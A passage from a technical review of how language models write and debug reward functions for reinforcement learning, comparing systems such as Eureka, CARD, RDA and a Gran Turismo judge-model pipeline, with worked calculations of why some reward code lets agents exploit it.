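| ARBO | not tested | 0.918 |

Each study's own method has the highest average, and Eureka beats RF-Agent in both studies. However, MLREF was best on only two of the ten tasks, while Eureka was best on five. ARBO's lead is the most convincing because its average in each difficulty group after 64 candidates already exceeded what any rival reached with 128. The 29.9% gain that Li and colleagues highlight is over the average of five rival methods. The gain over Eureka, the strongest of the five, is 16%.

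Results on individual tasks vary far more than the averages suggest. Eureka's success rate at pouring water from a kettle was 0.441 in one study and 0.965 in the other. The studies used different language models and budgets, and a single search can succeed or fail by luck, so a difference of a few points between two methods is little evidence that one is better.

The choice of language model matters at least as much as the search. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, Eureka with GPT-4o did better on average across seven tasks than RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o in MLREF, its results on three tasks fell to an average of 40.9% of the original. When they removed the pool of modules instead, the results fell to 73.2%. ARBO gained almost nothing when it used a model that doesn't reason before answering.

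*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, provides a more neutral test. The researchers rebuilt 14 published methods in a common framework and compared six of them with equal amounts of policy training. REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions and combines the better ones, performed best. No other method consistently beat the rest. This ranking may not be stable, since REvolve came fourth of the five rival methods in Li and colleagues' tests, with an average of 0.655.

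The same researchers tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. One was showing the model the last four rounds instead of one, which supports the complaint about Eureka's short memory. Another was summarising the feedback. Later rounds brought smaller gains in their tests, probably because most reward functions are weighted sums and the model ends up adjusting the weights. A team with a limited budget would probably do better with a strong language model in a simple loop than with the most elaborate search.

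### What the fitness function cannot see

Suppose a person wants a mug to stand upright on a shelf, but the fitness function returns 1 whenever the mug is on the shelf at the end. Four candidates might behave like this.

| Reward code | What the arm learns | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance term has the wrong sign | Moves away from the mug | 0 |
| Pays for holding the mug near the shelf | Hovers and never lets go | 0 |
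| Rewards a mug lying on its side | Lays the mug on the shelf | 1 |
| Rewards an upright mug | Stands the mug on the shelf | 1 |

The search removes a coding error and an exploitation without anyone having to find them in the code, which is a large practical benefit. But it can't distinguish the third candidate's misreading of the task from the fourth's correct reading. If laying a mug down is easier, the third might succeed in 95% of attempts and the fourth in 80%, and the search would then select the third. More rounds, a better memory or a cleverer agent would only make it select the wrong one more reliably.

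Someone could fix this by adding "upright" to the fitness function. That is usually easier than writing a good reward function, because a fitness function only has to measure success, not guide an untrained policy towards it. But the person can still easily leave out something that matters. DrEureka's fitness function for running measured only speed, and it gave a higher score to the robot that dragged its hip.

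*A Bird's-Eye View* gives more severe examples, including two simple control scripts written for HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. One script made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, yet both scored about as well as high-scoring trained policies on the benchmark's own measures for walking and crawling. In another benchmark, for robots that assist patients, a policy scored well at scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The policy did badly on the benchmark's second score, which was for what the patient would prefer.

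The second score revealed the problem partly because the search had never used it. Other searches could also hold back a measure, such as peak contact force, and check it only on the final policy. Once a search chooses candidates by that measure, the measure becomes part of the fitness function, and candidates can be selected for satisfying it in ways nobody intended.

A judge model can also replace the fitness function altogether. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes two nearly identical searches, one that ranks candidates by the benchmark's reward and one that ranks them by a judge model's assessment of recorded images. The second did better than most of the published methods that use the benchmark score. The researchers had used benchmark scores on four tasks to choose its settings, but the result held when they left those tasks out. A judge model can take the whole instruction into account,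 including words that nobody turned into a formula, but it can't reliably judge what the images don't show, such as how hard a robot is pressing.

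## Finding out why reward code failed and repairing it

A search like Eureka's drops reward code that scores badly, usually without finding out what was wrong with it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat failed reward code as a program to debug. Their system trains an agent briefly, looks for signs of known faults and tells the language model what to fix. It calls the model at most four times for each reward function, and the training runs on ordinary processors.

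They tested it in 13 environments. Nine come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent turns, walks, picks things up and opens doors. The other four use the MuJoCo physics simulator, two for reaching and two for running or hopping. All agents trained with PPO, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the reward code for the main tests. Most results are averages over ten random seeds. Each seed had its own reward function, so differences between seeds reflect both the code and luck in training.

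Most of the evidence comes from two grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. KeyCorridor is a similar task set along a corridor.

### Two common faults

Wang and colleagues took 49 reward functions that had been sent back to the model for revision and labelled each by its main fault. In 23, the reward given at every step grew large enough to outweigh the reward for finishing, a fault they call reward flooding. In 17, the model had misunderstood the environment. For example, MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, and a model that mistakes these numbers for compass directions will reward the wrong action. The other nine were rare or mixed cases, and only one of those had rewards that were simply too small.

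Misunderstandings were the main fault in the grid worlds, and flooding was the main fault in the MuJoCo tasks. The researchers who devised these categories also applied them. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with their labels in 35 of the 49 cases and missed 8 of the 23 cases of flooding. The sample also leaves out first drafts that worked, so it doesn't show how often reward code fails.

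Misunderstandings are probably the easier fault to prevent, because the original prompt only summarised the interface. For a later experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt that documents all seven actions and every guaranteed field, so the model has less to guess.

Misunderstanding an action number is a coding error, and reward flooding can lead the agent to exploit the reward. Neither category covers misreading what the person wanted. The environment defines success here, and the system stops revising the reward code once the policy trained with it succeeds often enough.

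### When walking pays better than finishing

One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and collected a high reward, but reached the goal in only about 5% of runs.

The discount factor was 0.99, so an agent that moves forward forever earns

0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

To compare this with finishing, assume that a run ends after 640 steps and that success pays 1 minus a small deduction for time, which leaves 0.94 at step 40. (I.e. the usual MiniGrid rules.) An agent that moves forward on every step and reaches the goal at step 40 then earns

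0.02 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) / 0.01 + 0.94 × 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.66 + 0.64 = 1.30

The step limit hardly matters, because 640 forward steps already earn 1.997.

An agent must turn, pick up the key and open the door to reach the goal, so the next table also gives the totals when only half the steps are forward.

| Forward steps | Never finishing | Goal at step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Half | 1.00 | 0.97 |

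An agent walking in the tightest possible circle turns after every step, so half its actions are forward moves, and the share is higher in wider circles. If the code rewards the forward action whether or not the agent moves, the agent can get the full 2.0 by pushing against a wall.

The near tie in the second row is still bad for learning. An untrained agent earns 0.02 the first time it steps forward, while agents without shaping reached the goal only 2.3% of the time. An agent may therefore learn to circle before it has reached the goal more than once or twice.

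Cutting the bonus to 0.005 would make finishing the better choice in both rows. A more common repair is to give the bonus once for each milestone, such as picking up the key, and record that the agent has received it. One-time bonuses lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, but an agent can't keep collecting them by repeating the same actions.

### The repair loop

The procedure for a grid world has five steps.

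1. The language model writes a reward function, and the system checks that it runs.
2. An agent trains on it for 500 episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task.
3. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the revisions stop. Otherwise, simple rules look for faults. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the task). If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, the warning is that the shaping may be too weak.
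4. The model receives its old code, the numbers, any warning and a fixed list of common faults, and writes a new version. The system repeats this up to three times.
5. A new agent trains from scratch on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

There is also a rule for stalled learning, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes and therefore never fires in a 500-episode test.

One seed of DoorKey-8×8 shows how the loop works. The first draft gave the agent a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in the short test. The model removed the reward for holding the key and added one for progress across the grid, which raised success to 67%. It then increased the milestone rewards to 0.5, and success reached 78%. The final version dropped the rewards for exploring and penalised the agent for standing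 still too long. After full training the agent succeeded 99% of the time, though some of that last improvement must come from training for six times as many episodes.

### How much the diagnosis adds

Wang and colleagues compared the full loop with several simpler methods. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| First draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
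| First draft, trained for 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three separate drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision from numbers alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision from numbers and the fixed list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full repair loop | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The first drafts averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. That is close to the largest possible, so most drafts must have either worked almost perfectly or failed almost completely.

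Giving the model only the success rate and average reward, with a request to write something better, helped little. On KeyCorridor, the revised code did worse than the first drafts, possibly by chance. Adding the fixed list of known faults accounts for most of the improvement on KeyCorridor, and the extra gain from a specific warning is too uncertain to distinguish from luck. On DoorKey-8×8, the whole gap between the fixed list and the full loop comes from a single seed that scored 1%. Without that seed, the fixed list averages about 97%, the same as the full loop.

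This comparison also favours the loop, because the prompt for the first drafts described the interface less fully and left out the list of faults. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, in which the first draft and the repair loop started from the same complete interface description and the same advice. They tested Haiku 4.5 and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on both tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A population method with four model calls and the same number of training episodes was also competitive.

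Ten seeds are few for results that vary this much, so the repair loop may still help. But someone with limited time should first document the interface and list the known faults in the original prompt, which takes almost no effort.

The reported 86.7% success rate on KeyCorridor also looks optimistic. The researchers reran the standard loop four times for other experiments, with three to five seeds each time, and success averaged 40%, 53%, 55% and 71%. Even in the main experiment, one seed reached only 19%. The DoorKey-8×8 result replicated much better, with reruns above 90%.

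One of these reruns tested whether a richer description helps. Removing the text messages describing game events raised success on KeyCorridor from 55.2% to 86.8%. Some messages reported progress with irrelevant objects, and the model seems to have written code that rewarded this progress. The difference could be luck, since there were only five seeds, but extra information could plausibly lead to worse reward code in this way.

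### False alarms

The reward-hacking rule can't distinguish an agent that walks in circles from one that has learned part of the task. In the example above, the second revision gave a reward of 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door. An agent that had learned both steps but hadn't yet found the goal would have an average reward of about 1 and a success rate of zero. The model would then receive a warning about reward hacking and might remove rewards that were working.

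Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened on KeyCorridor, where turning the rule off raised success from 71% to 100%. But that experiment had only three seeds, and turning off the rule for stalled learning, which never fires, was followed by a drop from 71% to 18%. Since success can differ by 53 points after a change that does nothing, the 29-point rise is weak evidence for their suspicion.

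The evidence from the two locomotion tasks is much clearer, because the cause is visible in the rule. These tasks measure speed and balance and have no success condition, so the success rate is always recorded as zero, while the average reward can be around 2,000. Every short test therefore triggered a warning about reward hacking, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

The researchers replaced the rule with one that checks whether reward falls or stalls during the short test. The false alarms stopped, but performance didn't clearly improve. For HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the score went from 2,040 to 2,215, about the same as the first draft's 2,190. For the one-legged Hopper, it went from 525 to 472. Training a Hopper on its default reward for 1,600 episodes, the total the original loop had used, gave a score of 882.

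### Tasks where shaping did harm

In LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a room without stepping into lava, agents without shaping succeeded 64.4% of the time. The first drafts lowered this to 38.2%, and repair raised it only to 54.4%. In FourRooms, the success rate was 27.2% without shaping, 19.9% with the first drafts and 23.3% after repair. Human-written shaping did even worse there, at 17.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that intermediate rewards interfere with exploration when the rooms are open and the steps have no fixed order.

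A repair loop that compares each version only with the previous one would record an improvement in both environments. Noticing the harm requires also training an agent on the plain task reward. Sometimes even good shaping isn't enough. For example, every method stayed below 1% on a task that involves moving a ball out of the way before unlocking a door.

### Bad code or bad luck

Before rewriting a reward function, it's worth finding out whether the code is to blame. Suppose J is an agent's final score and f is the reward function it trained on. Then the variance of J splits into two parts:

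Var(J) = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f])

Var_f(E[J | f]) measures how much average scores differ between reward functions. E_f(Var[J | f]) measures how much scores differ between training runs on the same function. Rewriting the code can help a lot if most of the variance comes from differences between functions, and much less if it comes from differences between runs.

To estimate the split, Wang and colleagues trained five reward functions with five training seeds each, which makes 25 runs per task.

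| Task | Reward code | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes interactions, such as code that works with some seeds and fails with others. On DoorKey-8×8 the code clearly matters most, though the plausible range for its share is 66% to 100%. On KeyCorridor the range is 0% to 90%, so five functions were too few to estimate the code's share well.

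Retraining the agent on the same reward code with just two or three new random seeds can help show whether the code caused a failure. If every run fails, the code is a likely cause. If some runs succeed, more training or different settings may help more than another revision of the code.

### Checking a revision before training on it

Training is usually the slowest part of the loop. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that sometimes skips training. An agent trains on the first draft of the reward code, and the system records its successful and failed runs. When the language model revises the code, the system recalculates the reward for each recorded run. If the successful runs score higher than the failed ones in more than 80% of comparisons, an agent trains on the new code. Otherwise, the model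 gets the comparison as feedback and revises the code again.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD with GPT-4 on 12 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill2. Policies trained on CARD's reward functions beat those trained on expert reward functions on three tasks and matched them on seven. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka, mostly because it writes one reward function at a time instead of 16. The reduction in training is smaller. CARD made only two revisions, and an agent has to train on the first draft anyway, so the check could skip at most one training run per task.

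Sun and colleagues found that about 12% of CARD's code failed to run, compared with 17% for Eureka and 48% for Text2Reward. Xie and colleagues had reported a failure rate of only 13% for Text2Reward without an example. Sun and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4, and some of the failures they counted were functions that ignored the required template.

Their example of unlocking a door shows what the check can detect. In the first revision, the model added a reward for turning the lock but wrote in a comment that it was a placeholder. This reward was twice the first of the four numbers that describe the lock's orientation, assuming that this number rises as the lock turns. In many simulators that number is 1 when an object hasn't turned, in which case the reward would be almost at its maximum before the robot touched anything. The revision had no effect on the success rate. After feedback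 that successful runs should score higher than failed ones, the model removed this term and added a reward of 10 for finishing. The success rate then rose sharply.

The check can miss faulty reward code because it compares the average reward per step, while training maximises the total. Sun and colleagues chose the average deliberately, since failed runs often last longer and can collect more reward just by continuing. In the DoorKey-8×8 example, the agent that walks forward for 640 steps averages an undiscounted 0.02 per step, while the one that reaches the goal at step 40 averages about 0.04. The faulty code therefore passes the check, even though never finishing earns the higher discounted return (2.0 against 1.3). Comparing discounted totals as well would catch the fault.

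### From symptom to test

The reward may also never reach the agent. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) examined a system for the board game Connect Four that looked up a language model's stored scores for each move. The lookup found a score only 34% of the time in one version and 43% in another, so the agent got no extra reward for most moves, a fault that nobody could have found by reading the scores.

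They also tested a rule-based reward by reversing its sign. Agents won 57.2% of games without the extra reward, 46.7% with it and 2.8% with its sign reversed. The drop to 2.8% shows that the reward reached the agents and strongly influenced them, even though it didn't help with its original sign. If reversing a reward's sign changes nothing, the first thing to check is whether the reward reaches the agent.

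| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but success stays near zero | A repeated payment outweighs the goal | Compare discounted totals for a successful run and one that never finishes |
| Reward and success both stay near zero | Rewards are too small, out of reach or tied to the wrong action | Replay a successful run and list which terms pay |
| The same code works with some seeds only | Unstable or insufficient training | Retrain with more seeds, then for longer |
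| Agents do better without shaping | Intermediate payments interfere with exploration | Remove one term at a time and retrain |
| Reversing the reward changes nothing | The reward doesn't reach training, or is negligible | Count the training steps on which it is not zero |
| A revision makes a working policy worse | The model changed something useful, or luck | Retrain both versions with the same new seeds |

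Comparing totals and replaying runs takes minutes, so those tests should come before any that need retraining. Keeping every version of the code is also useful, because a revision can make performance worse. When Sun and colleagues allowed a third revision, performance improved on the harder tasks, such as unlocking the door, but dropped considerably on two others, pressing a handle sideways and turning a faucet.

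## Judging behaviour by watching it

Eureka's search needs a fitness function, and the repair loop in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* needs a success rate. Some tasks have neither, such as showing good sportsmanship in a race, which nobody has a formula for. Other tasks have a formula that leaves something out, so a humanoid meant to push a package to a target can get the maximum score by throwing it there. In both cases someone has to watch what the policy does. Because a search can produce dozens of policies, several systems now use a judge model instead of a person for most of the watching. The judge compares or scores rollouts (recorded runs of a policy).

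### A race without a success formula

Ma and colleagues (the Gran Turismo team, not the Eureka team) assume that no fitness function is available during the search. Their whole task description is "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The system then runs four rounds of these steps.

1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. For each one, it first describes the reward terms in English, then turns them into code and sets their weights.
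2. A filter checks the ten reward functions against the judge model's earlier preferences and keeps the best five.
3. An agent trains on each of the five for a fifth of the usual time.
4. The judge model, GPT-4.1, compares the five agents two at a time, which takes ten comparisons.
5. A statistical model turns the ten results into a ranking.
6. One of the researchers watches the top agent and writes comments. GPT-4o receives the comments, the winning reward code and the training statistics, and writes the next ten.

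After the last round, new agents train on the winning reward function for the full time.

A race lasts 10 to 30 minutes, which is too much video for the judge model. It gets only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner, so a foul on the third lap can't affect the result. This footage is cut into 15-second clips. For each clip, the judge receives video of both agents and the game's numerical data, and describes how the agents differ. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent. It can't call a tie. Ma and colleagues found it important to show both agents together, because the comparison can still be right when some details of the descriptions are wrong.

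The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each agent i a strength sᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

An agent with a strength of 3 therefore beats an agent with a strength of 1 three times out of four. A program finds the strengths that best fit the observed results. Here every pair meets exactly once, so ranking the agents by strength gives the same order as counting their wins. The model is more useful when a search skips or repeats some comparisons.

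### Checking reward code against earlier preferences

The filter in step 2 uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues proposed. It needs a set of recorded pairs and the judge's preference for each. The new reward code calculates the average reward per step for both recordings in a pair. If the preferred recording gets the higher average, the code matches the judge on that pair. For code that matches on P of n pairs, the coefficient is

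σ = (2P − n) / n

Code that matches on 8 of 10 pairs scores (16 − 10) / 10 = 0.6. Full agreement gives 1, full disagreement gives −1, and agreement on half the pairs gives 0. The calculation takes little compute because it only runs the code on old recordings and doesn't train anything.

The filter probably did little in the racing experiments, because there were no earlier preferences in the first round and only 30 by the fourth. Ma and colleagues later pooled the 400 preferences from their ten runs and tested how well the coefficient predicted which of two reward functions would train the preferred agent. It needed about 100 preferences to do comfortably better than guessing. The test was also somewhat generous, because the preferences the coefficient had to predict included those used to calculate it.

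Ten preferences are too few to rule out luck. Reward code that agrees with the judge only by luck has about a 5% chance of matching at least 8 of 10 independent preferences, which gives a score of 0.6 or more. Among ten such reward functions, the chance that at least one scores that high is 43%.

Averaging the reward per step also has the same weakness as the check in CARD, which can approve code that gives more total reward for never finishing the task. This matters more in a task like putting a mug on a shelf than in a race, where the agent keeps driving and the recordings differ in length.

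### Ten runs against a superhuman driver

Ma and colleagues compared their agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman Gran Turismo racing agent whose reward function took experts a long time to refine. They also included a human player with more than 25 years' experience of the series, who regularly ranks in the top 5%. Each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Any agent that spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents counted as finishing last.

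Two simpler versions of the system ran alongside the full one. One wrote a single reward function per round and relied on the researcher's comments, as Text2Reward does. The other kept the judge but replaced the researcher's comments with a summary by a language model. Each version ran ten times.

| | Full system | One candidate per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
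| Runs within the contact and track limits | 10 | 8 | 3 | – | – |
| Runs that placed better than GT Sophy | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Average distance to the leader, best run (metres) | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 | 549 |

It's impressive that one vague sentence and a few comments can produce an agent that beats GT Sophy, though only three of the ten runs produced one. The 243-metre figure comes from the best run.

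The human comments had the clearest effect in the table. Without them, seven runs broke the limits, compared with none in the full system, a difference too large to be luck. The differences between 10 and 8 valid runs, and between 3 and 1 winning runs, could easily be luck. The table is therefore better evidence for keeping a person involved than for adding a judge.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the version without human comments. The language model that wrote the replacement summary was instructed not to say whether any behaviour was good or bad, so the summary could mention that a car left the track without presenting this as something to fix.

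The evaluation may also overrate all the agents. Ma and colleagues collected 100 races for each agent and kept only the middle half by performance, so an agent that causes a serious crash in one race out of ten might still appear to drive cleanly.

The same system trained one agent to race in reverse and another to drift as much as possible. Each took a single run, and the people who watched the results considered them successful.

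### How often the judge agrees with people

Ma and colleagues also tested the judge model directly. They picked ten rounds at random, each with five agents, which made ten pairs per round. Ten people who knew the game each watched 20 to 30 pairs and chose the better agent in each, without being told the judge's choice. Each pair had at least two viewers.

| Compared with people | Information | Agreement |
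|---|---|---|
| Other people | Video | 78.5% |
| Judge model | Video and game data | 74.1% |
| Judge model | Game data only | 71.5% |
| Judge model | Video only | 63.0% |

With the game data, the judge agrees with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The judge does much worse with video alone, so most of its apparent ability to watch behaviour comes from reading the game data. That works well in a simulator, but the data cover only what the simulator records.

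The researchers treat the 78.5% as an upper bound, but a good judge could exceed it. Suppose that each pair has a better agent and that every person picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 78.5% implies that q is about 0.88, so a perfect judge would agree with people about 88% of the time. On the same assumption, the actual judge picks the better agent about 82% of the time with all its data and 67% of the time from video alone. With all its data, it is a little less reliable than one person who knows the game, but with only 100 pairs, a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

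### Marking a robot's work subtask by subtask

Other tasks have a success measure, but it doesn't capture how the agent succeeds. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system for such tasks in which GPT-5 both writes the reward code and judges the results.

GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks, usually five to ten. It writes four or eight reward functions, each a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks, and an agent trains on each one. For every agent, GPT-5 receives images from three rollouts and the values of the reward terms over time. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The reward function with the highest average score is kept for the next round. GPT-5 can then reword one subtask that seems to have caused trouble, and it revises the reward code to address the reported failures.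 The search runs for five rounds.

One task is to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact with it. Eureka's policy threw the package. RDA's early policy leaned its torso against the package to push it, and reached full success within two rounds. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5 because contact was weak and uneven, and reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands.

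In the first draft printed in the paper, the code scales the reward for moving the box by the average of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 1 and the other 0, the robot still gets half the reward. The revision uses the lower of the two scores, so in that case the robot gets nothing for moving the box.

GPT-4.1 rated videos of the policies for instruction alignment, which is how closely the behaviour follows the whole instruction, not just whether it reaches the end state. The researchers converted these ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale. On the package task, RDA's alignment began at 0.30, although its success rate was already perfect, and later rose to 0.68. Eureka's alignment was 0.28.

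A judge can enforce how a task is done only if the instruction describes it, so whether the torso push was wrong depends on the instruction's wording. The full instruction in the paper's appendix asks for both hands on the box. The shorter version in the main text doesn't mention hands, and a robot that leans on the box is arguably keeping contact and pushing.

### Alignment scores and success rates

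Lee and colleagues tested RDA on four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench and twelve robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill, with three random seeds each. Eureka used the same reward-writing model and amount of training.

| Benchmark | Reward design | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanoidBench | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| | Human | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| ManiSkill | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
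| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Human | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The human figures for HumanoidBench come from the paper's text. Its results for individual tasks average only 0.16 for alignment and 0.05 for success.

On HumanoidBench, RDA followed the instructions more closely but succeeded slightly less often. The results for each task make its lead in following instructions look less certain.

| HumanoidBench task | RDA alignment | Eureka alignment | RDA success | Eureka success |
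|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Open a door | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

RDA's policies never succeeded at the basketball task, yet they received a perfect alignment score. The rating instructions reserve the top mark for videos in which the agent achieves every goal, and the researchers report that learning to catch the ball interfered with learning to throw it. Either the judge model scored failed attempts as successes, or the published scores contain an error. Without basketball, the alignment gap on HumanoidBench shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

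The ManiSkill gap also depends on two tasks. RDA's alignment was much higher for plugging in a charger (1.00 against 0.33) and standing a peg upright (1.00 against 0.46). On the other ten tasks, Eureka's average alignment was slightly higher, at 0.96 against 0.94. Eureka's policies succeeded every time at the peg task, so their low alignment there could not be seen from the success rate alone.

The alignment scores have other problems. Lee and colleagues chose the older model, GPT-4.1, for the final ratings to reduce bias, but it and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI and may still rate the same behaviour highly. This would help RDA more than Eureka, because RDA's search selects policies that score well with GPT-5. No people rated the videos, so the results don't show that a person would prefer RDA's policies. The description of the scale also can't be quite right, because dividing a rating between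 1 and 5 by 5 gives at least 0.2, yet some of the published scores are 0.

I.e. the evidence that watching helps is fairly good for the package and the charger, and weak for the size of the average gain.

### The same writing model with better feedback

Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the package and charger tasks.

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
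| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also starts training from the last round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analyses rollouts visually | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also divides the task into subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the improvement in alignment came with the visual analysis, which helps explain why the earlier reward code went wrong. GPT-5 wrote the code throughout, from the same instruction, and the judge had no extra information about what the person wanted. If GPT-5 had thought the person wanted the package thrown, a report that the robot was throwing it would have given GPT-5 no reason to change the code. So GPT-5 probably understood the instruction from the start, but with only numbers as feedback, it couldn't tell that the policy was doing something else.

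This evidence covers two tasks, and the instruction for the package is unusually explicit, so it doesn't show that misreadings are rare when a person writes one short sentence. RDA also uses the judge's scores both to revise reward functions and to choose between them. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing better, and the evidence doesn't separate the two effects.

The benefit of subtasks is less certain. Lee and colleagues say that subtasks raised the success rate from 83% to 100%. But in the paper's main results, the full system succeeded 67% of the time on the charger and 100% on the package, an average of 83%, the same as without subtasks. If those numbers are right, subtasks did not raise the success rate here.

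Watching the agent's behaviour as well doesn't reduce the training needed. A full search takes roughly 20 to 40 hours of GPU time for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 for a HumanoidBench task. Cutting the number of reward functions per round from eight to one lowered alignment from 0.84 to 0.46 and success from 1.00 to 0.20.

### A fault that is hard to see on video

Lee and colleagues print an early reward function for the package task and the judge's report on one rollout. The report uses different names for the reward terms, so it probably describes an agent trained on another candidate reward function, but it still shows what a judge can overlook.

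In that rollout the robot pushed the box almost to the target and then stayed pressed against it. Success requires the box to be within 10 centimetres of the target. The box was close from step 312 until time ran out, but the run never counted as a success. The judge concluded that the robot had missed the threshold or placed the box imprecisely.

The printed code suggests another explanation. Delivering the box earns a bonus of 8 and ends the run. Before that, the robot can earn close to 1 at every step for standing upright, staying behind the box, keeping the box near the target and so on. The discount factor is 0.98, so a robot that earns just 0.5 per step and never finishes collects

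0.5 / (1 − 0.98) = 25

That is about three times the bonus for delivery. Under this code, the robot gets more reward for leaving the box just outside the target area than for delivering it. The same flooding fault made an agent walk in circles in DoorKey. If the other candidate had similar proportions, the robot was exploiting its reward rather than failing at precise placement.

The next revision addressed only the hands. Later policies did deliver the box, so either the later code used different reward proportions or training never found the behaviour that earned more reward.

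A judge model can sometimes detect this kind of fault. On the charger task, GPT-5 detected that a robot arm was holding the plug in front of the socket without pushing it in, and identified the cause as a reward that was already high there and barely rose with further progress. But images and step-by-step values don't show discounted totals, so a judge model can't replace comparing the totals for a finished and an unfinished run.

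### Measures written by the model itself

A language model can also judge policies without images, by writing its own measures of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that works this way. The user describes the machine and the objective in words, without providing source code or a fitness function. Language models write candidate reward functions, agents train on them, and the system records the numbers from each run. Language models then create performance measures that suit the objective and use them to rank the candidates.

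Cardenoso and Caarls report that LEARN-Opt's results are comparable to Eureka's or better, and say that cheap language models can find reward functions as good as those from larger models. They also found that the average candidate fails, so users should run the system several times and keep the best result. LEARN-Opt's own measures determine which result is best, so they need to be accurate.

An advantage of written measures over a judge's opinion is that a person can read them. If the measure for the mug task checks only the mug's final height and position, a reader can easily see that it doesn't check whether the mug is upright. However, the measures can't cover anything missing from the recorded numbers. Like the success code in Heng and colleagues' system, they can also repeat a misreading that is already in the reward.

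*Prompt-to-Policy* (Chung, Ha and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to RDA. Its software divides reward design among several language-model agents with separate roles and uses a judge model to assess rollouts. The software supports models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it could be a convenient way to test whether judge models from different companies give the same assessments.

### When the writer and the judge share a misreading

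If the judge shares the misreading that leaves the mug lying on its side, it gives the video full marks because the mug is on the shelf. Its score then matches the reward code's, even though the result isn't what the person wanted.

How often a misread instruction gets past the judge depends on how similar the two models' errors are. Suppose the writing model misreads 10% of instructions. If the judge independently makes the same mistake 10% of the time, only 1% of instructions are misread without the judge noticing. If the judge always reads instructions the same way as the writing model, it misses all 10%.

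The model that writes the reward and the model that judges the behaviour can be expected to share errors. Both usually receive the same instruction, so a word the person left out is missing for both. They may also be the same model, as in RDA, or come from the same company, as in the Gran Turismo system. In RDA, the judge also scores the policy against subtasks that GPT-5 wrote, and is prompted to use the values from the reward code as evidence.

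Those values can be misleading. In the revised package code that Lee and colleagues print, the contact score doesn't measure touch. It depends mostly on

exp(−5d)

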